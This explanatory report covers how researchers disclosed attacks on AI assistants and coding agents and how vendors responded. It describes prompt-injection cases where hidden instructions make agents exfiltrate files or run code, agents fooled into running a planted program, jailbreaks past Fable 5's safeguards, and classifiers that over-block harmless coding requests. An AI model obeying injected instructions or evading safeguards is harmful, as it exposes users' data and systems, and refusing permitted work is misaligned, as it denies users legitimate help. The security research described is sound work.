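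People who handle sensitive data can also turn on Lockdown Mode, which limits live browsing, web images and other ways for data to leave. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting doesn't change memory, and a malicious instruction in an uploaded file can still affect ChatGPT's answers. Check Point bypassed the setting through ChatGPT's web page previews, and OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026).

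Companies have meanwhile begun trying to plant memories for profit. In February Microsoft (2026) described websites whose "Summarize with AI" buttons contained hidden instructions telling the visitor's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The count doesn't show how many assistants followed the instructions, but the attempts show that outsiders want to change people's AI memories even when they aren't stealing data.

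Red-teamers can now send reports like the one OpenAI closed in 2024 to the company's Safety Bug Bounty, and its safety and security teams can pass reports to each other. But a prompt injection report has to show a harmful action or a leak of sensitive information, and OpenAI doesn't specify whether a false memory alone counts. A red-teamer could make a stronger case without building a data-theft attack. In a test account with an invented allergy, they could show that a planted memory makes ChatGPT recommend a dangerous meal.

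## Coding agents and connectors, 2025 to 2026: findings ruled outside the threat model

A developer's threat model covers the attacks the developer commits to defending against, and users are responsible for other risks. Similarly, a lock maker is responsible if a burglar picks the lock, but not if the customer lets the burglar in. Software companies draw this kind of line because otherwise every customer mistake would count as a product flaw.

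AI agents make it hard to decide which security findings a threat model should cover. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex read and edit a programmer's files and run commands on the programmer's computer. Connectors let an agent use other programs, such as a database or the messaging service Slack, and many follow Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP). An agent reads text written by strangers and acts on it with its user's permissions, so a user can unknowingly give an attacker access. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) describes vendors who ruled prompt injection, user error and browser problems out of scope. For now, a company can decline a report this way even if it accepts every fact in it. The article argues that vendors and customers should agree on who handles which risks, as cloud companies and their customers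 eventually did.

### Connectors that nobody maintained

Anthropic had published sample connectors for programmers to learn from, including one for SQLite, a widely used database. Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* describes how the SQLite connector was vulnerable to SQL injection, in which an attacker's text runs as a database command. Programmers have known for well over a decade how to prevent this.

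In the security company's example, a business's customers request help through a web form. An attacker could submit a fake request containing instructions for the business's AI support agent. When the agent worked through the open requests, it might follow those instructions and email the customer list to the attacker.

Anthropic archived the connector on 29 May 2025, which left the code online but ended its maintenance. Trend Micro reported the flaw on 11 June. Anthropic replied that the flaw was "out of scope" because the code was an archived demonstration, and it planned no patch. Anthropic had a reasonable case, since it had clearly labelled the code as unsuitable for real products. But people had copied the connector more than 5,000 times, and nobody knows how many of those copies were used. An official patch would have helped only the owners who noticed and applied it.

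Anthropic didn't dispute that the flaw existed, so attacking a real support system would have added nothing. Trend Micro instead published instructions for repairing the copies. No official fix was coming, so keeping the flaw secret longer would mainly have withheld those instructions from the people who needed them.

Rehberger, who had found the ChatGPT memory flaws, reported a data leak in Anthropic's Slack connector on 27 May 2025. Anthropic archived the connector two days later, according to Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory*. Anthropic also archived its SQLite connector that day, before Trend Micro had reported anything, so both may have been removed in a general clear-out rather than in response to his report.

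A larger dispute concerned MCP itself. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* argued that Anthropic's software kits for building connectors expose products to attackers who want to run their own commands. The firm called this a design decision rather than a coding error and estimated that up to 200,000 installations were vulnerable.

According to Tom's Hardware, OX Security's researchers ran commands on six live services with paying customers and got a test package into nine of 11 MCP catalogues. Their work led to at least ten CVEs rated high or critical in other developers' products. The makers of two of those products, LiteLLM and Bisheng, released patches. OX Security repeatedly asked Anthropic to change the kits, a change that would have protected many products at once, but Anthropic kept the design.

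The same research therefore prompted some developers to act but not others. LiteLLM's developers had to repair a flaw in their own product, whereas Anthropic regarded the behaviour as part of the design. More successful attacks could show how many products inherited the problem, but not who was responsible for preventing it. Running commands on six live services also carried the risks that Hacktron took at OpenAI.

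### The report that Anthropic reopened

In autumn 2025, Claude could run code in an isolated workspace with limited internet access. The default setting was called "Package managers only", but besides software downloads it allowed access to Anthropic's own service, where customers can upload files. Rehberger found that a document with hidden instructions could make Claude upload a user's data to an attacker's Anthropic account. In his demonstration, the attacker obtained the user's latest conversation. The attack worked on his first try, then failed repeatedly until he found a more reliable version.

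He reported the flaw through HackerOne on 25 October. A reviewer closed it an hour later as "explicitly out of scope" and called it a model safety issue, much as OpenAI had classified his report on false memories. Piao and colleagues found Anthropic among the nine vendors most encouraging towards AI reports, so a welcoming policy didn't guarantee a careful first reading.

Rehberger published the attack but withheld its exact text. In Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, he objected to the classification: "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." The setting's name also supports his objection, because users who saw it could reasonably have expected private files to stay inside the workspace.

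On 30 October, after he had published, according to SecurityWeek, Anthropic told him that flaws of this kind were in scope and that a "process hiccup" had led to the closure. Publication probably prompted Anthropic to reconsider, since he mentions no stronger exploit in those five days. He mentions no private appeal either, so a short message asking Anthropic which rule excluded data theft might also have worked.

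The flaw remained after the report was accepted. In January 2026, Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for everyday office work, and two days later the security firm PromptArmor used the same weakness to steal files from it. An ordinary-looking Word document contained invisible instructions that led Claude to upload a loan estimate from the demonstration folder without asking the user for approval. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrates the attack on Claude Haiku, a smaller model, and describes a similar theft with Opus 4.5, which was known to resist injections better.

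Anthropic had warned users to keep sensitive files away from Cowork and to watch for suspicious actions. PromptArmor said it published because of this warning, since users had to know what a suspicious action looked like. It also quoted the programmer Simon Willison, who thought it unfair to expect people who don't program to spot one.

By 16 January, Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and was preparing to update Cowork's workspace, according to *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026). This was almost twelve weeks after Rehberger's report, which had proposed letting the workspace contact only the logged-in user's own account. PromptArmor's technical proof was largely the same as Rehberger's, but its demonstration also involved a new product, financial documents and a lot of publicity, any of which may have influenced Anthropic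 more than the proof did.

### What a click on "trust" covers

When a programmer opens a folder in Claude Code, Claude Code shows a prompt to confirm that they trust it. A stranger who shares an app can include settings in its folder that name a connector and approve it in advance. If the programmer downloads the app, opens the folder and presses Enter, which selects "yes", the connector starts immediately and can read passwords and other projects on the computer.

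Anthropic declined a report of this in spring 2026. According to *TrustFall*, by Utevsky, a researcher at the security company Adversa AI, Anthropic's position was that anyone who accepts the prompt consents to the project's entire configuration. In October 2025 Anthropic had patched a flaw that started connectors before the prompt appeared, because that attack crossed the boundary, whereas an attack that begins after the user accepts does not. Utevsky accepted that Anthropic could draw the boundary there, but argued that users were not giving informed consent.

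Anthropic's position has some merit, because programmers often run other people's code, and a malicious project that they trust can harm them in many ways that no coding agent could prevent. If Anthropic treated every such case as a flaw, it would have to decide which projects deserved trust.

But consent means little if users don't understand what they are agreeing to. An earlier version of the prompt warned that the project could run code through connectors and let users open the folder with connectors turned off. Anthropic removed both the warning and the option in version 2.1. The newer prompt mentions that Claude can "read, edit, and execute files here", although a connector can also reach files elsewhere.

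Anthropic also treats a similar danger more strictly. If a project's settings would let Claude act without asking permission, a red warning appears with "No, exit" already selected. Anthropic told Utevsky that the two settings operate on different surfaces, and that the red warning is an extra layer of defence on one of them. That may be why the connector setting has no red warning, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic removed the milder warning.

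The consent argument is weakest when no one is present to consent. Some projects use Claude Code to check changes that outsiders submit, and the prompt never appears in those automated runs. Whoever set up the checks presumably trusts their own project, but they haven't agreed to run connectors chosen by any outsider who submits a change. Utevsky demonstrated this on a test project with an invented secret.

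After Anthropic declined the report, he tried the attack on three other coding agents: Google's Gemini CLI, GitHub's Copilot CLI and Cursor CLI. It worked on all three, though their prompts differed.

| Agent | Does the prompt mention connectors? | Does it list them? | Preselected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
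| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Trust |

Utevsky concluded that the problem was an industry convention, and that a researcher can privately report a vulnerability "but not a convention". This is a poor reason not to contact the other companies. GitHub could have added a warning to its own prompt whatever its competitors did, and sending three emails would have taken little effort. Google's prompt also shows that a company can tell users more without abandoning the feature.

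On 7 May Utevsky published two proofs of concept. One opens the computer's calculator, a traditional, harmless way to show that code has run. The other, for automated systems, sends the machine's secrets to an address chosen by whoever runs it. He meant it for people testing their own systems, but an attacker could use it with little change. Publishing the warning was justified because Anthropic had refused to act and users could protect themselves with a setting he described. The calculator proof and a recording would have supported the warning just as well without the second proof.

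Attackers have already targeted people who open projects in coding agents. 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* reports that hackers planted password-stealing code in Microsoft's own projects, and that Microsoft shut down more than 70 of them. The hackers may have used a different flaw, but asking users to trust only familiar sources would not have been enough, because a careful user could easily have trusted a project from Microsoft.

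Anthropic responded differently when an attack broke a rule that the user had set. Users can forbid Claude Code to run particular commands, but Adversa AI's *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* showed that Claude Code could stop checking those rules when a command was long enough. It then asked for approval without saying that the user had banned the command. Anthropic seemed to have fixed the flaw by 4 April 2026, shortly after publication. There was little room to dispute consent, because the users had explicitly refused it. But Adversa AI's account mentions no private report, so it can't show whether publication was necessary.

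### Friendly Fire

Approval prompts are tiring, and people who see dozens a day may stop reading them. Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's auto-review therefore let an AI check approve many commands for the user. On 8 July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute published Friendly Fire, an attack on both.

Milanov and Khlaaf added a malicious program and misleading documentation to a copy of geopy, a free library for finding places on a map. They then asked each agent to test the library's security. The agents mistook the program for one of the library's own security tools and ran it, which let the attacker run code on the user's computer. The attack was designed for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it also worked unchanged on Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In some runs the newer Claude models noticed something odd, such as files that didn't belong to the original library,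 but ran the program anyway.

The AI Now Institute wrote that both companies' disclosure policies excluded the attack, but that it had still told them about its findings and offered to help them verify or reproduce the attack. Its brief gives no date for this contact and records no reply. The companies could therefore have had anything from hours to months of notice, and there is no evidence that either dismissed the report.

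The researchers may have been right about the policies, but submitting the attack would have tested this. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty might have accepted it if it met the 50% threshold, but Milanov and Khlaaf reported only that they had repeated it "numerous times, with success". Anthropic would also have found it harder to rely on the user's consent, since the attack didn't need the user to approve a malicious configuration. It deceived a check that Anthropic offers as a safer alternative to letting the agent run everything.

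Milanov and Khlaaf published promptly so that organisations could take precautions. They also argue in the brief that changing the models cannot fix the flaw. If that is right, a 90-day deadline would have been less useful than it is for an ordinary bug. The companies could still have used some time to block this version or warn customers.

The public package contained a harmless program in place of the malicious one, so outsiders could check the central claim, that an agent would run a stranger's program, without receiving malware. AI companies and other researchers could request the malicious program. But the public package also included the misleading documentation, which an attacker could combine with their own harmful program.

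Vaughan (2026) argues in *The Friendly Fire Exploit* that Codex's default settings block the attack. This is consistent with the experiment, in which the researchers used standard installations with the autonomous mode switched on (The Hacker News, 2026). The AI Now Institute replies more generally that attackers may be able to escape an agent's restricted workspace, but its own exploit didn't try to. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against delegating approval to an AI check than against using Codex with its defaults.

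The institute goes further, recommending that agents able to run arbitrary code never read untrusted material. This would prevent the attack but also rule out much of the security work that the companies advertise. Neither company could follow that advice with an ordinary patch, which may be why a working exploit was so unlikely to lead to one.

### Fixed without telling users

Claude Code's sandbox restricts which files the agent can access and which websites it can contact. Anthropic says that an attacker who controlled an agent without network limits could steal sensitive files, so a flaw in those limits falls within its threat model. Aonan Guan, who leads cloud and AI security at Wyze Labs, complained that Anthropic fixed two such flaws without properly warning Claude Code's users.

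The first flaw could make the sandbox allow all websites when a user had told it to allow none. Anthropic released a fix on 26 November 2025, and the flaw received a CVE, but only for the software library behind the sandbox. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) lists its severity as 1.8 out of 10. Lyons (2026) reports in *Even Claude agrees* that Guan asked for a separate CVE for Claude Code, and that Anthropic refused because "The root cause is in the library". Many people who use Claude Code have never heard of the library and would not look up its flaws.

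Lyons credits Guan with reporting this first hole, but GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* thanks Ben Drucker (username "bendrucker"). Guan certainly reported the second hole, which let an attacker disguise a forbidden web address as a permitted one. He sent it to Anthropic on 3 April 2026, but Anthropic had already shipped a fix on 31 March, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*. Anthropic closed his report as a duplicate of its own finding.

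Guan didn't dispute the dates, and closing a duplicate is normal practice. His exploit couldn't have sped up a fix that was already finished. He objected that Anthropic had published no CVE, advisory or release note for a hole that had existed for more than five months. He told Lyons that someone without a sandbox knows they don't have a boundary, whereas "the user with a broken sandbox thinks they do."

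Anthropic replied that anyone could view the fix in its public code. But attackers read code changes and few users do, so once the fix was public, withholding a warning hid the flaw mainly from the people it had endangered. Updating Claude Code would stop further theft, but users also needed to change any password stolen in January, and only those who knew about the flaw would think to do so.

Google and Microsoft have handled findings similarly. Guan and researchers from Johns Hopkins University attacked three AI agents that work on GitHub, from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's GitHub. They hid instructions where outsiders can write, such as in comments and the titles of proposed code changes, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. Google's agent publicly posted its own secret access key. Google paid a $1,337 bounty,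 according to Guan's account on ThreatCluster.

GitHub had added three further protections against the theft of passwords and keys, and Guan got past all of them. Microsoft first dismissed his report as a "known issue" and then paid $500 in March 2026, according to Rankiteo's *GitHub, Anthropic and Google*. It isn't clear why Microsoft changed its position. The bypasses would have been a good answer to the first dismissal, since a company may know about prompt injection in general without knowing that its defences fail.

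Lyons (2026) reports in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that all three companies paid, but none had issued a CVE or a public advisory by 15 April. Anthropic did update its documentation to warn about untrusted code changes, according to Rankiteo. Customers who had deliberately stayed on an older version could still lack the fix and not know why they should install it.

A red-teamer in this position has already persuaded the developer and now needs to reach its users. Guan published his account of the second sandbox hole on 20 May, seven weeks after the fix. Users needed to know the affected versions and the dates, and they needed advice to replace any passwords or keys the agent could have reached. He could give them that without publishing a working exploit.

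## Claude Fable 5, 2026: a jailbreak finding taken to the government

In June 2026 researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5, a new Anthropic model, and Amazon's chief executive told the US government about it. By the following night nobody could use the model. There is little evidence that Anthropic had dismissed the finding before Amazon went to the government.

### From release to shutdown

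Anthropic's Mythos models can find unknown flaws in software and combine them into complete attacks. In April, Anthropic released the first one only to selected organisations, including Amazon, under an arrangement called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own software before attackers had anything similar. On Tuesday 9 June it released a successor in two versions. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners, while Fable 5, the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, went on general sale.

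Some of these safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block it if a request or answer appears to involve help with a cyberattack. The model itself is separately trained to refuse such requests, so a jailbreak may get past one safeguard but not the other.

Anthropic's first public dispute over Fable's safeguards was with Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker, not with Amazon. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Pliny posted what he said was a bypass covering cyber and chemistry topics. Anthropic had rejected the claim by the morning of 12 June. According to the summary in OffSeq's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* (2026), the prompts had got around the model's conversational refusals but left the classifiers working. Pliny's screenshots couldn't settle the dispute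 because readers couldn't tell how dangerous the answers were.

Amazon didn't publish its researchers' finding. On Thursday 11 June, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. According to two people familiar with Amazon, cited in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Bessent was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon also shared a written report with officials that night, and at least five other companies had called the government by Friday morning.

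Accounts of Friday 12 June conflict. An official told Axios that the government had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a call at 1 p.m., Washington time, to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", and was given no details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get approval before letting anyone abroad, or any foreign national in the United States, use either model. This included its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

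Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled. On 18 June Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal. The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, after an absence of about two and a half weeks.

The jailbreak may not have been the government's only reason to act, and a similar report about a company on better terms with the White House might have led only to a phone call. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a quarrel over military uses of its models. Officials had also lost trust in the company when it gave about 50 more organisations access to Mythos, and the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, according to a Washington Post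 report that Herrera and Nolan cite. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* adds that Anthropic released Fable before the government had set up a review process promised in an executive order of 2 June. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had told the government the release date several times and heard no objection.

### What Amazon told Anthropic, and when

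Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic" of the jailbreak, but they don't say when or describe what Amazon sent. If Amazon began testing when Fable went on sale on Tuesday, Anthropic had the finding for two days at most before Jassy mentioned it to the White House.

By Friday evening Anthropic had reviewed a report "that we believe is the basis of the government's directive", according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. That wording suggests that officials had not told Anthropic which report they were relying on. Anthropic had also sent a copy to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and created Microsoft's first bug bounty. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that Anthropic asked for her opinion and that nobody expected an export control, which implies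 that she had the report before the order, though she gives no date. The Atlantic, as quoted in Willison (2026), calls the document the White House's report, while Axios calls it Amazon's. It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic was already assessing a report from Amazon in the normal way or first saw the document during Friday's argument.

The claim that Anthropic dismissed the finding comes from one anonymous person familiar with the government's thinking, who told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access "rather than dismissing as isolated". The remark could refer to Anthropic's response to Amazon, but it fits Friday's calls at least as well, when officials were demanding a withdrawal and Anthropic was arguing that the jailbreak was minor. Disputing a finding's severity for a few hours is different from closing the report,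 as OpenAI did with Rehberger's report on false memories.

It is also unclear whether Amazon meant to escalate. Fortune (2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies, which doesn't sound like an appeal against one developer's decision. If Amazon wanted to pressure Anthropic, it allowed far less time than any deadline in software security. Even the 30 days that Project Zero plans to allow from 2028 would have ended in July.

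### Was it a jailbreak?

The researchers collected open-source code with publicly known flaws and wrote new code with planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus (an older, weaker line of Claude models) to review the code for security problems. Fable refused, but it complied when they asked it to repair the code instead. In several manual steps, they turned the output into scripts that test whether the repairs work. This account comes from Moussouris, who believed she was the only outside expert to have read the paper.

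She concluded that the researchers hadn't bypassed a safeguard. Defenders need a model to find a bug, fix it and confirm that the fix holds, and in her view Fable had done just that. She warned that blocking the behaviour would make the model worse at defence. Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, but she told The Atlantic that it wasn't paying her. She also sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, the agency that issued the order.

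Anthropic's description changed slightly. Its statement on 12 June said only that "previously known, minor vulnerabilities" had been identified. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 June, added that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. That code may be one of the scripts that Moussouris described. The surest way to test a repair is to run the attack against it, so the same few lines can serve as a defender's test or as the start of an exploit.

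Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities as Fable. All eight models that Anthropic tried could reproduce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

This is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what the technique can do. Known flaws and deliberately planted ones are often easy to find, so a weak model and a strong one may score the same on them. Someone would have to try the technique on flaws that the weaker models miss to learn whether it could release Fable's full ability. Anthropic's published comparison doesn't include such a test.

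The government's position makes most sense if it was worried about what else the technique might unlock. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass Mythos. On this view, a gap in Fable's safeguards is serious even if the first person to exploit it gets nothing valuable. But the government never published evidence that the technique had unlocked anything valuable, and by Anthropic's account it offered the company only "verbal evidence" before the order. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, the government said the jailbreak came from a "highly credible trusted partner". A source's credibility is a reason to investigate quickly, but it doesn't show how much a jailbreak unlocks.

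Amazon hasn't publicly explained how it interpreted the finding. A spokesperson said only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it stood to lose from the shutdown, though it may also have worried about attacks on its cloud customers.

The evidence therefore supports Anthropic on what Amazon had demonstrated but leaves open what the technique could have done. Amazon could have reduced that uncertainty in private with a harder test. It could have planted flaws in its own code that only Mythos could find, then checked whether Fable found them after the reworded request. Anthropic would have had much less room to call the finding minor if Fable had succeeded, and Jassy would have had little to tell the White House if it had failed.

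### The repair and the requests it blocks

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. When a request is blocked, the user is notified and the request goes to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says that when the technique does get through, the answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

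Even with a 99% block rate, an attacker may get through by trying repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). In practice the attempts are unlikely to be independent, and a hundred blocked requests from one account should attract attention. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days partly to catch such attackers.

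The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledges this but gives no rate. Because attacks are rare, even a low rate could mean many harmless requests blocked for each attack stopped. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that programmers send a million harmless requests a day and attackers use the technique 50 times. A classifier that wrongly flagged 0.5% of the harmless requests would divert 5,000 of them, or about 100 for every attack it stopped.

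Anthropic had already designed Fable's classifiers to be over-cautious, blocking some requests that are probably harmless so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past them reaches only this "safety margin" and not dangerous material. According to Anthropic, Amazon's finding fell within that margin. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, published in Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security professionals, describes running into the margin while using Fable to look for academic papers on jailbreaks, when the classifier moved the conversation to Opus 4.8.

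Anthropic blocked the behaviour, which Moussouris had said nobody could meaningfully fix, but the block had the drawback she had predicted. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that the organisations most in need of help will never qualify for Mythos and must now do more of their defensive work with a weaker model, while attackers can use foreign models that US export controls don't cover.

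The repair is also odd because the classifier redirects requests like Amazon's to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had found could identify the same flaws and produce the same exploit as Fable. The block protects people only if the technique could have gotten something more dangerous out of Fable. It may also have been necessary to get the controls lifted, whatever its value for security.

Later tests suggest that Fable's safeguards were strong by the industry's standards. In July the AI safety organisation FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to make four leading models reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test, but that an attacker could break those of either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 for less than $300. But CNAS notes that,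 by Anthropic's own account, Britain's AI Security Institute had built a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic, Amazon and the government had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) has rated software flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades. In early July Anthropic published a draft equivalent for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had been working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale scores each jailbreak on four axes.

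- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score is 4, for output at the level of an expert, or that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. Output that is often wrong scores lower, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the good parts.
- Breadth: how many targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. If it works on only one vulnerability, it scores 0.
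- Ease of weaponisation: how little work and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, once the attacker knows it.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. It earns the full score if it is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be. It scores 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work, or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential.

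The sum of the four scores determines the level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can then raise the level but not lower it. They might raise it if no repair is likely soon, if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another open finding, or if it has already produced something dangerous, such as a critical new flaw in widely used software. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A public prompt that switches off a model's safeguards across many kinds of attack rates CJS-4, and a harmless example from common programming tutorials rates CJS-0.

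Scoring starts with capability gain. If that is zero, scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021 in a widely used logging program. Before other tools could find the flaw, a jailbreak that led a model to it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every security scanner now detects Log4Shell and an attacker would gain nothing from the model's help.

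This rule stops companies from treating every rude or trivial answer as an emergency. Given Anthropic's tests on weaker models, it would probably also have put Amazon's finding at CJS-0. That result deserves some suspicion because Anthropic drafted the scale after the dispute. Resilient Cyber argues more broadly that a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates will have a credibility problem, and suggests moving the work to an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit that sets security standards. The newsletter's author is a founding member of OWASP's AI scoring project, so he has a stake in that suggestion.

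The rule can also give a technique too low a rating if the reporter has tried it only on easy examples. A red-teamer whose finding is rated CJS-0 has good reason to build a stronger proof that the jailbroken model can do something freely available models can't. With a cyber jailbreak, the tester can do this on their own code and show the result only to the developer. A tester of biological or chemical jailbreaks can't safely do the same, because the stronger proof might itself be hazardous.

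### One jailbreak scored before and after publication

Suppose a tester spends several weeks developing a prompt that gets a model to find a kind of website flaw that weaker models usually miss. The prompt works on many sites, typically on the second or third try. The tester reports it privately, and the developer accepts that it works but doesn't fix the problem. A month later the tester publishes the prompt. Let *C*, *B* and *E* be the tester's first three scores, and *D* the full score for discoverability.

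| Axis | Confidential | Published | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | *C*, above 0 | *C* | Weaker models still miss the flaws |
| Breadth | *B*, above 0 | *B* | It works on the same sites |
| Ease of weaponisation | *E* | *E* | This axis already assumes that the attacker knows the technique |
| Discoverability | 0 | *D* | Anyone can now copy the prompt |
| Total | *C* + *B* + *E* | *C* + *B* + *E* + *D* | |

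The tester has added *D* points to the total without improving the jailbreak. If the first total was close to the next level, the finding moves up at least one level. Anthropic proposes to use the levels to decide how fast it responds, so a frustrated tester could reasonably expect publication to bring a faster response.

The higher score is accurate, because a jailbreak that a thousand criminals can copy is more dangerous than one that a single researcher keeps private. A scale that left out this difference would mislead a developer deciding which of several jailbreaks to fix first. But the tester caused the increase in danger, and users bear the risk until the developer fixes the jailbreak. The incentive to publish is also strongest where publication does the most harm, because publication raises the score only when the jailbreak gives attackers something new. If capability gain is zero,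 the finding stays at CJS-0 after publication, and the tester gains nothing by publishing.

A developer could remove much of this incentive by calculating both totals when the report arrives and scheduling the repair according to the higher one. The tester would then not need to publish to get a faster response, and the developer would be ready if the technique leaked. The developer could still use the lower total to decide whether to take emergency measures that night, such as switching off a feature.

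The zero for confidentiality has another weakness. A trusted reporter can keep a technique secret, but somebody else may find it. That risk led Project Zero and Anthropic to shorten their deadlines for software flaws, and jailbreaks can be even easier to rediscover. Thousands of programmers, for example, ask models to repair code every day. Anthropic's draft gives full marks to a technique that is easy to find and zero to one that a trusted reporter keeps secret, without specifying which rule applies when both are true, as seems to be the case with Amazon's finding.

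CNAS published a rival scheme on 26 June. It rates a jailbreak by how many kinds of forbidden request it works on, whether it survives long conversations and autonomous tasks, how dangerous the released material is, and how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique. Publication raises the rating here too, but CNAS distinguishes publishing a technique from publishing the exact prompt. A tester who warns the public in general terms would therefore raise the rating less than one who posts a prompt for others to copy.

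By November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had proposed another CVSS-style scale, which grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). The newsletter Resilient Cyber warns that competing scales could leave everyone translating between them. It also points out that a jailbreak's severity depends on where the model is used. The same technique could be a nuisance in a shop's chatbot but a disaster in an agent that controls a company's servers. Neither Anthropic's axes nor CNAS's include what the model can access.

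### Taking a dismissed finding to an official body

An independent researcher can't call the Treasury Secretary, and even well-connected testers have trouble getting developers to act. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests many leading models before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, he and his co-authors write that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how severe its findings are, set their own timetables and don't promise to act. An outside body that could check findings and back them would help.

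The executive order of 2 June set up a clearinghouse through which federal agencies handle cybersecurity vulnerabilities. Anthropic has promised to take part in it and to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks. Both promises rely on the developer to pass on findings, and a developer that has dismissed a finding as minor is unlikely to report it as significant. Anthropic's description includes no way for outsiders to submit reports themselves.

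CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to create a standing process for jailbreaks. Their staff would reproduce each reported attack, try it on other companies' models and rate its severity before anyone in government chose a response. They would also authorise public disclosure. This would have suited the Fable case well, because the main disagreement was about whether weaker models could do the same thing, and a technical team could have checked that within days. A researcher might still hesitate to use the process, because officials who controlled publication could keep a finding secret for longer than users' safety required. The NSA, which exploits software flaws for espionage, might have its own reasons to do so.

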